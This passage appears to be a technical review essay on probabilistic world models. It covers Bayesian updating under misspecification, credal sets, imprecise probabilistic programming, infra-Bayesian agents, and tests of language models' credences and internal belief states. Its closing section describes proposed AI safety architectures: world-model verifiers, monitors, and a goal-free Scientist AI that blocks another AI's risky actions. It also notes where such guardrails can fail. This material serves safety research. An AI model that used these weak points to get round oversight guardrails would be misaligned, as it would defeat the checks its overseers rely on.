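Wentworth and Lorell say that their design suits worlds with a lot of compressible structure. For example, a street of a thousand gardens has about 10⁶⁰² possible combinations of rain and sprinklers if each garden has its own weather. A program can cover them all with the three lines for one garden and a loop, because every garden works the same way.

But those few lines state only the prior. Once the agent has looked at all thousand lawns, recording which ones are wet takes about 855 bits on average, even with the best code. Most possible patterns of wet and dry lawns hardly compress. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one pattern in 2¹⁰⁰ has such a description.

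A probabilistic program can leave these details out by making a random choice for each lawn the agent hasn't seen. It needs only the right probabilities and the right dependencies between lawns. If a burst water main soaks the whole street, a program that treats the lawns as independent will make badly wrong inferences, even if it describes each lawn well.

A short description can also be too slow to use, like a one-line program that computes the last digit of the googolth prime. The success of physics, and of ordinary words such as "tree", suggests that much of our world has short, useful descriptions. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent needs several such descriptions at different levels of detail, and that standard probabilistic reasoning gives little guidance on when to switch between them or what to do when they conflict.

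### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.55, and an agent considers only the values 0.4 and 0.7, with equal credence in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, and every tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by an average of

0.55 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.45 × ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.0041

per flip. If 2,750 of 5,000 flips land heads, exactly as expected, the odds are about 900 million to one in favour of 0.4.

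Luck can easily outweigh this slow drift. With 2,800 heads in 5,000 flips, the odds are more than a billion billion to one in favour of 0.7. About a third of all sequences of that length favour 0.7, and in more than nine out of ten the agent ends up over 99 per cent sure of one of the two false values. As the flips continue, the drift outweighs luck and the agent's credence in 0.4 approaches 1.

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule only compares the agent's hypotheses with each other. If the agent checked 0.4 against the record itself, it would see that 2,750 heads is far too many, since 0.4 implies 2,000, give or take about 35. It would then have to think of a new hypothesis, because conditioning can't supply one.

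Demski and Garrabrant explain that one guarantee still holds. If the agent gives a hypothesis a prior credence of 1/2, its predictions lose at most one bit more in total than those of someone who believed that hypothesis all along. This guarantee is weak when the hypothesis predicts badly. With 2,750 heads, the agent loses about 330 bits more in total than someone who predicted heads with probability 0.55 throughout. The guarantee also doesn't prevent bad bets. Once the agent is convinced that heads has probability 0.4, it will pay up to 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 on tails, which is worth only 0.45.

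Without realizability, an agent's credences may also swing back and forth forever. This would happen in the coin example if the chance of heads were about 0.5533, where the two hypotheses fit equally well. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent's estimates of averages, latent variables and causal structure can be wrong.

The coin model is easy to fix if the agent starts by treating every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as possible. But the new model still assumes that the chance never changes and that the flips are independent. An agent can relax such assumptions by adding more hypotheses, but only until it runs out of memory or time.

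### Sets of probabilities

An agent can instead make a weaker claim that is more likely to be true, such as that the chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. It can represent this claim by a credal set containing a distribution for every chance in that range. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the term to Isaac Levi and the general theory to Peter Walley. The usual rule for choosing with a credal set C is to pick the action a that maximises

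min EU_p(a), over all distributions p in C,

where EU_p(a) is the expected utility of a under p. This rule follows from axioms about preferences, much as expected utility maximisation follows from Savage's.

Because the chance of heads could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the agent declines an even bet on either side. If it pays 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 on heads, it loses an average of 0.10 when the chance of heads is 0.4, and the same bet on tails loses an average of 0.20 when that chance is 0.7. Under the general rule in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), the agent pays at most the lowest probability of winning, which is 0.40 for heads and 0.30 for tails.

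These buying prices add up to only 0.70, but they don't expose the agent to a Dutch book, because the agent sells at higher prices. It asks at least 0.70 for a bet on heads and 0.60 for a bet on tails. The Dutch book argument assumed that an agent buys and sells at the same price.

However, a cautious agent can miss good bets. If the chance of heads is 0.55, a bet on heads at 0.45 is a good one, but the agent turns it down. With a wider interval, it would turn down even more good bets. If the agent allowed any chance from 0 to 1, it would never pay anything for a bet on either side.

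People often show similar caution. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on either of the other colours. No single probability distribution can justify this preference. Red has probability 1/3, so green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3. The worst-case rule justifies it because a bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while the urn might contain no green balls or no blue ones.

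### Random choices and unresolved choices

A program can state this kind of belief if its language has a second sort of choice. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, present such a language, IMP. It has coin flips with known probabilities and a command, `knight`, for a choice whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can measure. The urn becomes:

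```
red   = flip(1/3)
green = knight("split")
return if red then "red" else if green then "green" else "blue"
```

Suppose someone has to bet on green or blue, and tosses a fair coin to decide which:

```
red          = flip(1/3)
green        = knight("split")
bet_on_green = flip(0.5)
return (not red) and (bet_on_green == green)
```

The bet wins with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 whatever the split, so it is as good as a bet on red. This holds only if the split can't depend on the toss. If the person filling the urn saw the result of the toss first, they could leave out the chosen colour or make all the non-red balls that colour, so the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

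In the standard mathematical account of such programs, an unresolved choice may depend on anything that comes before it. Swapping the second and third lines would therefore change the answer from exactly 1/3 to the whole range from 0 to 2/3. In an earlier paper, *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024), Liell-Cock and Staton argue that the order of two lines shouldn't matter when neither uses the other's result. They also want to keep the ordinary rule that if both branches of an if-statement start with the same line, a programmer can move that line in front of the statement.

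These two rules conflict when unresolved choices have no names. If `knight` appears at the start of both branches, it could mean one choice shared by both branches or a separate choice in each. Liell-Cock and Staton show that the rules would make the two versions equal, even though they have different credal sets.

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming the choices, as in `knight("split")`. Choices with the same name share one unknown probability, while those with different names can vary independently. With the name "split", the bet wins with probability 1/3 whichever line comes first. To describe someone who fills the urn after seeing the coin, the modeller uses a different name for each result of the toss. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their ranges are never wider than those of the standard account, and that one can't treat any more programs as equal without breaking the rules or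 confusing different credal sets.

IMP finds the exact range by trying both extremes of every unresolved choice, so k choices require solving 2ᵏ ordinary inference problems. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move has an unknown chance of success between 0.6 and 0.9, so the probability of reaching the goal is between 0.36 and 0.81. Computing exact bounds is generally as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. IMP also has a quick method that gives a range that always contains the true one but can be far too wide. For one program whose expected score is 0, it gives a range from −5 to 5.

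These languages can express much less than Church can. The language in the 2024 paper has no recursion, so it can't express a world model like Wentworth and Lorell's with unresolved choices inside it.

IMP conditions on evidence by updating the distribution separately for each setting of the unresolved choices. Suppose the chance of rain in the garden is between 0.1 and 0.3. After the agent sees wet grass, its credence in rain ranges from 0.53 to 0.81.

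This method doesn't always let an agent learn. Suppose the agent believes that its coin has some fixed chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7. Flipping the coin doesn't change that chance, so if the agent updates each possibility separately and keeps them all, the interval never shrinks, even after 5,000 flips.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that learn with hypotheses of this kind. Each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, which means it contains every mixture of its members, and the agent has an ordinary prior over the hypotheses. To evaluate a plan, the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages these worst cases, weighted by the prior.

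On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained the idea with an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. It contains all the distributions for which this is true and leaves the odd-numbered bits open, so they could even be uncomputable. A single distribution has to give probabilities for every bit, and an agent with limited computing power can use only distributions simple enough to compute. Kosoy argues that an ordinary Bayesian agent is therefore wrongly certain that the whole world is computationally simple.

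Convex sets alone are not enough, because updating each distribution separately can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose the agent draws from the same urn and wins a prize if the ball is blue. If it isn't blue, the agent is told so and can still win the prize by guessing whether the ball is red or green. An agent planning in advance should guess green, which gives it a total chance of 2/3 whatever the split between blue and green. Guessing red gives only 1/3 if there are no blue balls. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't blue, separate updating makes green look like the worse guess, because there might be no green balls.

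| Guess if the ball isn't blue | Worst case before the draw | Worst case after separate updating | Worst case after the infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Green | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this change of mind by keeping track of what the agent would have gained in the cases it has ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of a belief as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. Its value for a utility function f is

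λ × E_μ[f] + b,

where E_μ[f] is the average of f under μ. When the agent makes an observation, it does three things to its beliefs:

- It removes the part of each μ that disagrees with the observation, without rescaling what is left.
- It adds to b the utility it expected from the part it removed.
- It rescales the whole set so that a constant utility of 0 still has value 0, and a constant utility of 1 still has value 1.

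Suppose a fraction β of the balls are blue. After the agent learns that the ball isn't blue, b is β, because the agent would have won if the ball had been blue. Guessing red is then worth 1/3 + β, and guessing green is worth (2/3 − β) + β, or 2/3. The worst-case values are the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan.

### What infra-Bayesian agents can guarantee

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove results about how well such agents can learn. In their setting, each hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions over observations for every action. Nature may choose any distribution in the set on each round and may take the agent's past actions into account. Regret over T rounds is

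T × (the best reward the agent could guarantee per round) − (its expected total reward),

in the worst environment that the hypothesis allows.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent benefits from the one that guarantees the most reward. Suppose it earns 1 for each correct guess about the coin. If the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, always guessing heads guarantees an average of 0.4. If the agent also has the true hypothesis that the chance lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and its regret is low for both, its average reward will approach at least 0.5.

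For tasks that have S states and A actions and restart every H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret over T episodes grows no faster than H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound is an open question. The restarts matter because an agent can't learn from a mistake that it never gets to correct. Kosoy's agenda treats irreversible mistakes as a separate problem for this reason.

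These results still require some hypothesis to be true. Appel and Kosoy fairly describe their assumption as much weaker than ordinary realizability, since it is easier to find a true statement about part of the world than a complete description of it. But if the coin's chance of heads is 0.75, the hypothesis that it lies between 0.4 and 0.7 is still false. A wider interval is more likely to contain the true chance, but it lowers the reward that the agent can guarantee. Someone has to choose the width, just as someone has to choose an ordinary prior.

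Kosoy also said in the interview that infra-Bayesianism solves a very large class of problems like Newcomb's. The agent uses a hypothesis that lets the predictor fill the boxes in any way, but gives the agent infinite utility if the prediction is wrong. A reliable predictor is never wrong, so the agent never sees anything that contradicts the hypothesis. The agent plans for the worst case, which can't be infinite utility, so it plans as if the prediction will be right and takes one box.

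This doesn't work if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the small one after seeing the large one full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the large box stays empty, so the prediction is never tested.

Under infra-Bayesianism, two agents trying to predict each other don't need to share a reflective oracle, because each can leave the other's behaviour partly unspecified. Kosoy said this gives optimal results in zero-sum games, where planning for the worst case is the right strategy. She expected useful guarantees for other games too, but had not yet proved them.

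Aryal and colleagues built what they call a first proof of concept, which handles small problems with no changing state. In their main experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the option that gives this reward more often also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent leaves open whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents in the table assign a prior probability to the world being risky and choose the option with the highest expected reward.

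| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent with a very bad prior, but no better than one with a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent with the good prior. Both kinds of agent had the true world among their hypotheses in every run, so the experiment tests the effect of a bad prior but not how either agent would cope with a world that its model doesn't include.

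## Do today's AI systems hold or use beliefs in this form?

People wrote the probabilistic models that the agents in the previous section use. Most prominent AI systems now rely instead on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, without anyone writing down what the networks believe.

A language model does contain one explicit distribution. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. But this distribution is about text. If the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.6 after "The grass is", it predicts what a writer would put next, and the writer might be describing an imaginary garden. Whether an AI system has credences about the world depends on which of three claims we have in mind:

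- The system contains an explicit probabilistic model, such as the garden program, which a person can read and an inference algorithm can run.
- The system behaves as if it updated such a model, so its stated probabilities are coherent and change as Bayes' rule requires.
- The system's internal states encode a posterior, which a researcher can recover from the activity of the network.

A system can satisfy one of these without the others. An agent that runs the garden program with a poor inference algorithm has an explicit model but the wrong credences. A network might output the right credences without containing anything a person could read as a program.

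### Language models that write probabilistic programs

One way to give a language model an explicit model of the world is to have it write the model as a program. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes that understanding a sentence means translating it into a probabilistic program. "The sprinkler runs one night in ten" becomes a definition, "the grass is wet" becomes a condition, and "did it rain?" becomes a query. The language model translates the sentences, and an inference engine computes the answer. The paper demonstrates the idea on small examples about uncertain events, family relations, physical scenes and other people's plans.

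In ordinary conversation, people leave most of the relevant facts unsaid. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, therefore built a system that also supplies the background knowledge. It uses the language model Llama-3.1-70B and works in four steps:

1. The language model turns the observations and questions into conditions and queries, using functions that it has not yet defined.
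2. It writes eight descriptions of the relevant background, each with a list of which quantities depend on which. It then scores them and keeps the best.
3. It writes a WebPPL program that defines the missing functions.
4. WebPPL answers the questions by rejection sampling.

In one story about tug-of-war, Kay beats Avery but pulls a shoulder muscle. The central part of the resulting program, simplified, is:

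```
strength = mem(athlete -> random strength)
hurt     = mem((athlete, match) -> flip(0.05))
pull(athlete, match) =
  strength(athlete) * effort(athlete, match)
  * (if hurt in an earlier match then 0.7 else 1)
```

The language model chose both numbers. If an injured athlete loses 30 per cent of their pull, as the program assumes, then at equal effort Kay now has to be 1.43 times as strong as an opponent to match them. Nobody measured the 30 per cent figure, but a reader can see it and change it.

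Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's. In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed descriptions of tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon tournaments and judged the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy, and the results of future matches. In the second, 80 people read descriptions that left out how these factors interact. In the third, 20 people judged stories to which other people had added new details, such as an energy drink. The system's answers generally matched people's about as closely as the answers from one half of the participants matched those from the other half. They were closer to people's answers than those from Llama-3.1-70B alone, with or without written reasoning, especially in the third experiment, but in the biathlon the system and Llama alone did about equally well.

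Llama by itself tended to overreact to surprising results. After a fast runner lost once to a slower one, it sometimes reversed its ranking of the two despite all the earlier results. A program with a prior over strength and a separate variable for effort can attribute the loss to low effort in that race.

The programs also contained mistakes. The system accepted the first program that ran, but a program can run without matching the story. Some programs did not limit an injury's effect to later matches until Wong and colleagues supplied an example of how to represent the order of events. They expect newer reasoning models to do better, both alone and when writing programs, so the gap they found may not hold for current systems.

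### Automatic models of other minds

*AutoToM* uses a language model to build a Bayesian network of somebody's mental states. The language model proposes the variables, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the conditional probabilities. The method then calculates the posterior and gives the network a score of

−H − αn,

where H is the entropy of the answer (a measure of uncertainty), n is the number of mental variables, and α is a small penalty for each one. If the score is too low, the method adds variables or looks further back in the story.

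For example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet. The first network leaves out her actions and gives a probability of 0.5 that she believes the roses are fresh. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. The method then adds her action and her goal, since someone arranging roses for a customer probably thinks they are fresh.

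The paper tested the method on five sets of questions, using the language model GPT-4o to make the estimates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | Network specified by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| BigToM (open-ended stories) | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| MMToM-QA (video and long text) | 44.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
| MuMA-ToM (several people, video and text) | 63.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
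| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 50.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 | 82.7 |

The gains are largest on questions that require many steps. On BigToM, Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 86.3 without any network, so the explicit model added almost nothing. All these language models are now old. The scoring rule also rewards confidence instead of accuracy, so it may rank a confidently wrong network above one that is rightly unsure.

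### Language models as priors and proposals

A language model can also generate hypotheses for an inference algorithm to weigh. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) considers the task of identifying an unknown program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The prior is the language model's own distribution over programs when it is given no examples. This resembles the query for Solomonoff induction, with a language model in place of the coin tosses that wrote each program. Nobody can calculate the posterior over infinitely many programs, so the method prompts the language model for programs that fit the examples and weights the samples.

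The paper's guarantees apply to the exact posterior. The quality of the samples affects only how well the method works in practice, but it matters a lot there, because no weighting can help if the language model never generates the right program.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models people with a similar combination. Its hypotheses mix ordinary language with code, and it reports that sequential Bayesian inference over these hypotheses explains human behaviour best across a range of learning tasks.

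A probabilistic program can also call a language model, as it would call `flip`. Staton's slides show an example from Alexander Lew and colleagues (2023), in which a language model has to continue "The Fed says" using no word longer than five letters. The obvious method, blocking each token that would break the rule, can get stuck because a token such as "mortg" is short enough but leads almost inevitably to "mortgage".

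Suppose the language model gives one opening a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, but only 1 per cent of continuations of the first obey the rule, compared with 50 per cent for the second. If neither opening itself breaks the rule, blocking tokens still picks the first 90 per cent of the time. Conditioning on the whole text obeying the rule gives the first opening a probability of 0.009/(0.009 + 0.05), or 15 per cent. Lew and colleagues approximate this posterior with sequential Monte Carlo. The inference about text is correct, but the sentence about the Fed may still be false.

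### Are language models' stated probabilities coherent?

Researchers can also ask a language model for its credences directly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested such answers for Dutch books, using questions about future events. They checked whether different descriptions of the same event get the same probability, whether the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to 1, and whether an event is at least as probable as any event that implies it.

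Suppose a model gives a film a probability of 0.30 of scoring 95 per cent or more with critics, but only 0.25 of scoring 90 per cent or more. A bookmaker can sell the model a bet on the first outcome for 0.30 and buy a bet on the second from it for 0.25, where each bet pays 1 if it wins. Whenever the first bet wins, so does the second, so the model loses at least 0.05.

Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats and together in one chat. Separate chats are the harder test, because the model has no access to its other answers. They are like the separate batches of runs that gave the agent in the garden credences of 0.71 and 0.30. If a model is coherent only within one chat, it may have constructed its credences during that chat and may construct different ones in the next.

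To test updating, the researchers used two games. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, with no fixed list of animals or questions. This tests whether the model's beliefs are consistent with each other. In ProteinWorld, the model runs experiments to classify an imaginary protein. Each game has newly invented names and randomly chosen probabilities, so the model can't rely on remembered facts. The researchers know how the data arise, so they can calculate the correct posterior. They measure the model's error with the divergence from variational inference, but average over the correct posterior instead of the model's own distribution. This measure heavily penalises giving up on a hypothesis too early. If the correct probability of a hypothesis is 0.1 and the model gives it 0.05, the hypothesis adds 0.07 to the divergence. If the model gives it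 zero, which the researchers replace with one in a million to avoid dividing by zero, it adds 1.15.

They also compare the model with a Bayesian agent that chooses its own experiments, because a model with bad beliefs may choose uninformative experiments. The comparison uses the probability that each assigns to the right answer, averaged over many games because a model that jumps to conclusions can win a single game by luck.

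Filbry and colleagues found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, calculated posteriors exactly when a formula existed and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of data. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no convenient formula. Earlier work had found that language models' conclusions depend on the order of the evidence, even when it shouldn't matter. The new result suggests that much of this problem disappears when a model can work through the calculation before answering.

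A reasoning model that writes and runs a simulation has an explicit probabilistic model for as long as the task lasts. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement, in which a language model writes code and an interpreter runs it, as a common design for AI agents. But an agent that has to decide whether to trust an email isn't given a fixed list of hypotheses and a prior, as it would be in ProteinWorld.

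### Training on posteriors from programs

A less explicit approach uses probabilistic programs to train a language model and then discards the programs. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent 14,912 situations from sport, healthcare and everyday life, with 59,633 questions about them. A language model also wrote a program for each situation in Pyro, a probabilistic language based on Python. The researchers ran inference on the programs to answer the questions, then trained two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, to reproduce the answers.

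The answers are numbers from 0 to 100, and the training penalty is

−Σ p(k) log q(k), summed over the possible answers k,

where p is the program's posterior and q is the language model's distribution. The penalty is smallest when q equals p, so it rewards the model for reporting the program's uncertainty. Training on the average answer alone would lose this information. If a posterior gives 60 a probability of 0.7 and 40 a probability of 0.3, the average is 54, which the program considers impossible.

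The trained models are another case of learned inference. Before training, the models often favoured multiples of ten. Afterwards, their distributions were closer to the programs' posteriors, even for patterns of evidence missing from the training data, and their estimates agreed better with people's.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, did worse on these questions than Llama-3-8B did before the extra training. The standard of correctness is a program that another language model wrote, so Gemini's worse performance may reflect either bad updating or different but reasonable assumptions about how much athletes vary in strength. ProteinWorld is a fairer test of updating because the researchers define the probabilities themselves.

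### Belief states inside transformers

A network that gives good answers might also represent a posterior internally. Adam Shai and colleagues looked for one in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). They trained the networks to predict sequences generated by simple hidden processes, for which the correct beliefs can be calculated.

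Suppose a machine is always in one of three hidden states, A, B or C. At each step it prints the letter of its state with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. An observer who knows all this but sees only the letters updates as follows:

| Letters seen | Credence in A | Credence in B | Credence in C |
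|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| A, then A | 0.956 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| A, then B | 0.375 | 0.555 | 0.069 |

The credences concern the state that printed the latest letter. Each row is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B and C. For one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The network was given no information about the hidden states, but when they fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct credences, the map's outputs formed the same fractal.

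This could mean only that the network represents its predictions for the next letter, so Shai and colleagues also used a process in which different beliefs give the same prediction. The process outputs bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows where a group starts gives the second bit a 50 per cent chance of being 1 whatever the first bit was, but needs to remember the first bit to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that the network's activations differed between such beliefs, although they had to combine several layers to see this.

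In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues studied how a transformer could calculate such beliefs. Bayes' rule handles observations one after another, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers found that the transformer carries out a partial form of Bayesian updating that attention can compute in parallel.

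These results support the claim about internal posteriors for small networks with known data sources. The test is hard to repeat on ordinary text because nobody has a list of the hidden states that produced it, which they would need to calculate the posterior to look for. A linear map also shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check that the predictions change as the new belief requires.

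Even a perfect match would be about the process that generates the text. A network needs to represent a mistaken author's mistake to predict that author well, but representing the mistake is different from believing it.

### Explicit world models for safety

Some safety researchers want to build AI systems around explicit world models instead of hoping to find them inside a neural network. One example is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A background paper for the programme, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), proposes a system with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier calculates how far the AI is guaranteed to meet the specification. The AI acts only within limits that this calculation supports. A monitor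 checks whether the assumptions still hold.

The proposal distinguishes six levels of world model, which Staton reproduces in his slides:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
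| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Staton calls probabilistic programming languages a good candidate for such models, because people can read them and use them to describe both physics and psychology. His example is Scenic, a language for describing traffic. In a few lines, a programmer can specify that a driver brakes hard when a pedestrian comes closer than some random distance between 4 and 7 metres, and otherwise keeps going. A verifier could use many such descriptions to estimate how often a self-driving car would hit somebody.

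*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different system, Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over the theories, weighted by their posterior probability. One proposed use is to block another AI's actions if they are too likely to cause harm. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

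Averaging matters because the most probable theory may understate the danger. Suppose one theory has a credence of 0.9 and gives an action a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while a rival theory has a credence of 0.1 and gives it a 30 per cent chance. If the limit were 1 per cent, a guardrail that relied only on the more probable theory would allow the action. The average weighted by credence is about 3.1 per cent, so Scientist AI would block it. This works only if the rival theory is among those the system considers.

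The main objection to both proposals is that an adequate world model may be too hard to write, check or run. Staton asks on a slide who would write it. Language models are the obvious candidates, and the tug-of-war programs show that they can write small models of situations they have not seen before. Those programs also contained errors about injuries. People found the errors by reading the code, which is an advantage over a network they can't read. But reading a program that covers a power grid and the people who run it would take far longer, and even a clear program can leave out something important.

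Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model only has to predict what the safety specification mentions, and that its predictions can be imprecise. A simpler model is easier to verify but predicts less accurately. They also want the model to represent uncertainty that has no known probability. The credal sets in the previous section are one way to do this, but if the resulting range of probabilities is too wide, the verifier will reject useful actions as well as dangerous ones.

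Inference is difficult even with small models. Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples to 500 in their third experiment because rejection sampling took so long on stories with unusual details. Better algorithms would help, and a verifier might need only an upper limit on the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to do the inference, but learned inference is least reliable in unusual situations, where a guardrail matters most.

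A verifier's guarantee is also only as reliable as the world model behind it. If monitoring reveals that the model predicts everyday events badly, the system can fall back on something safer. Monitoring offers less protection if the model is accurate until the first disaster.
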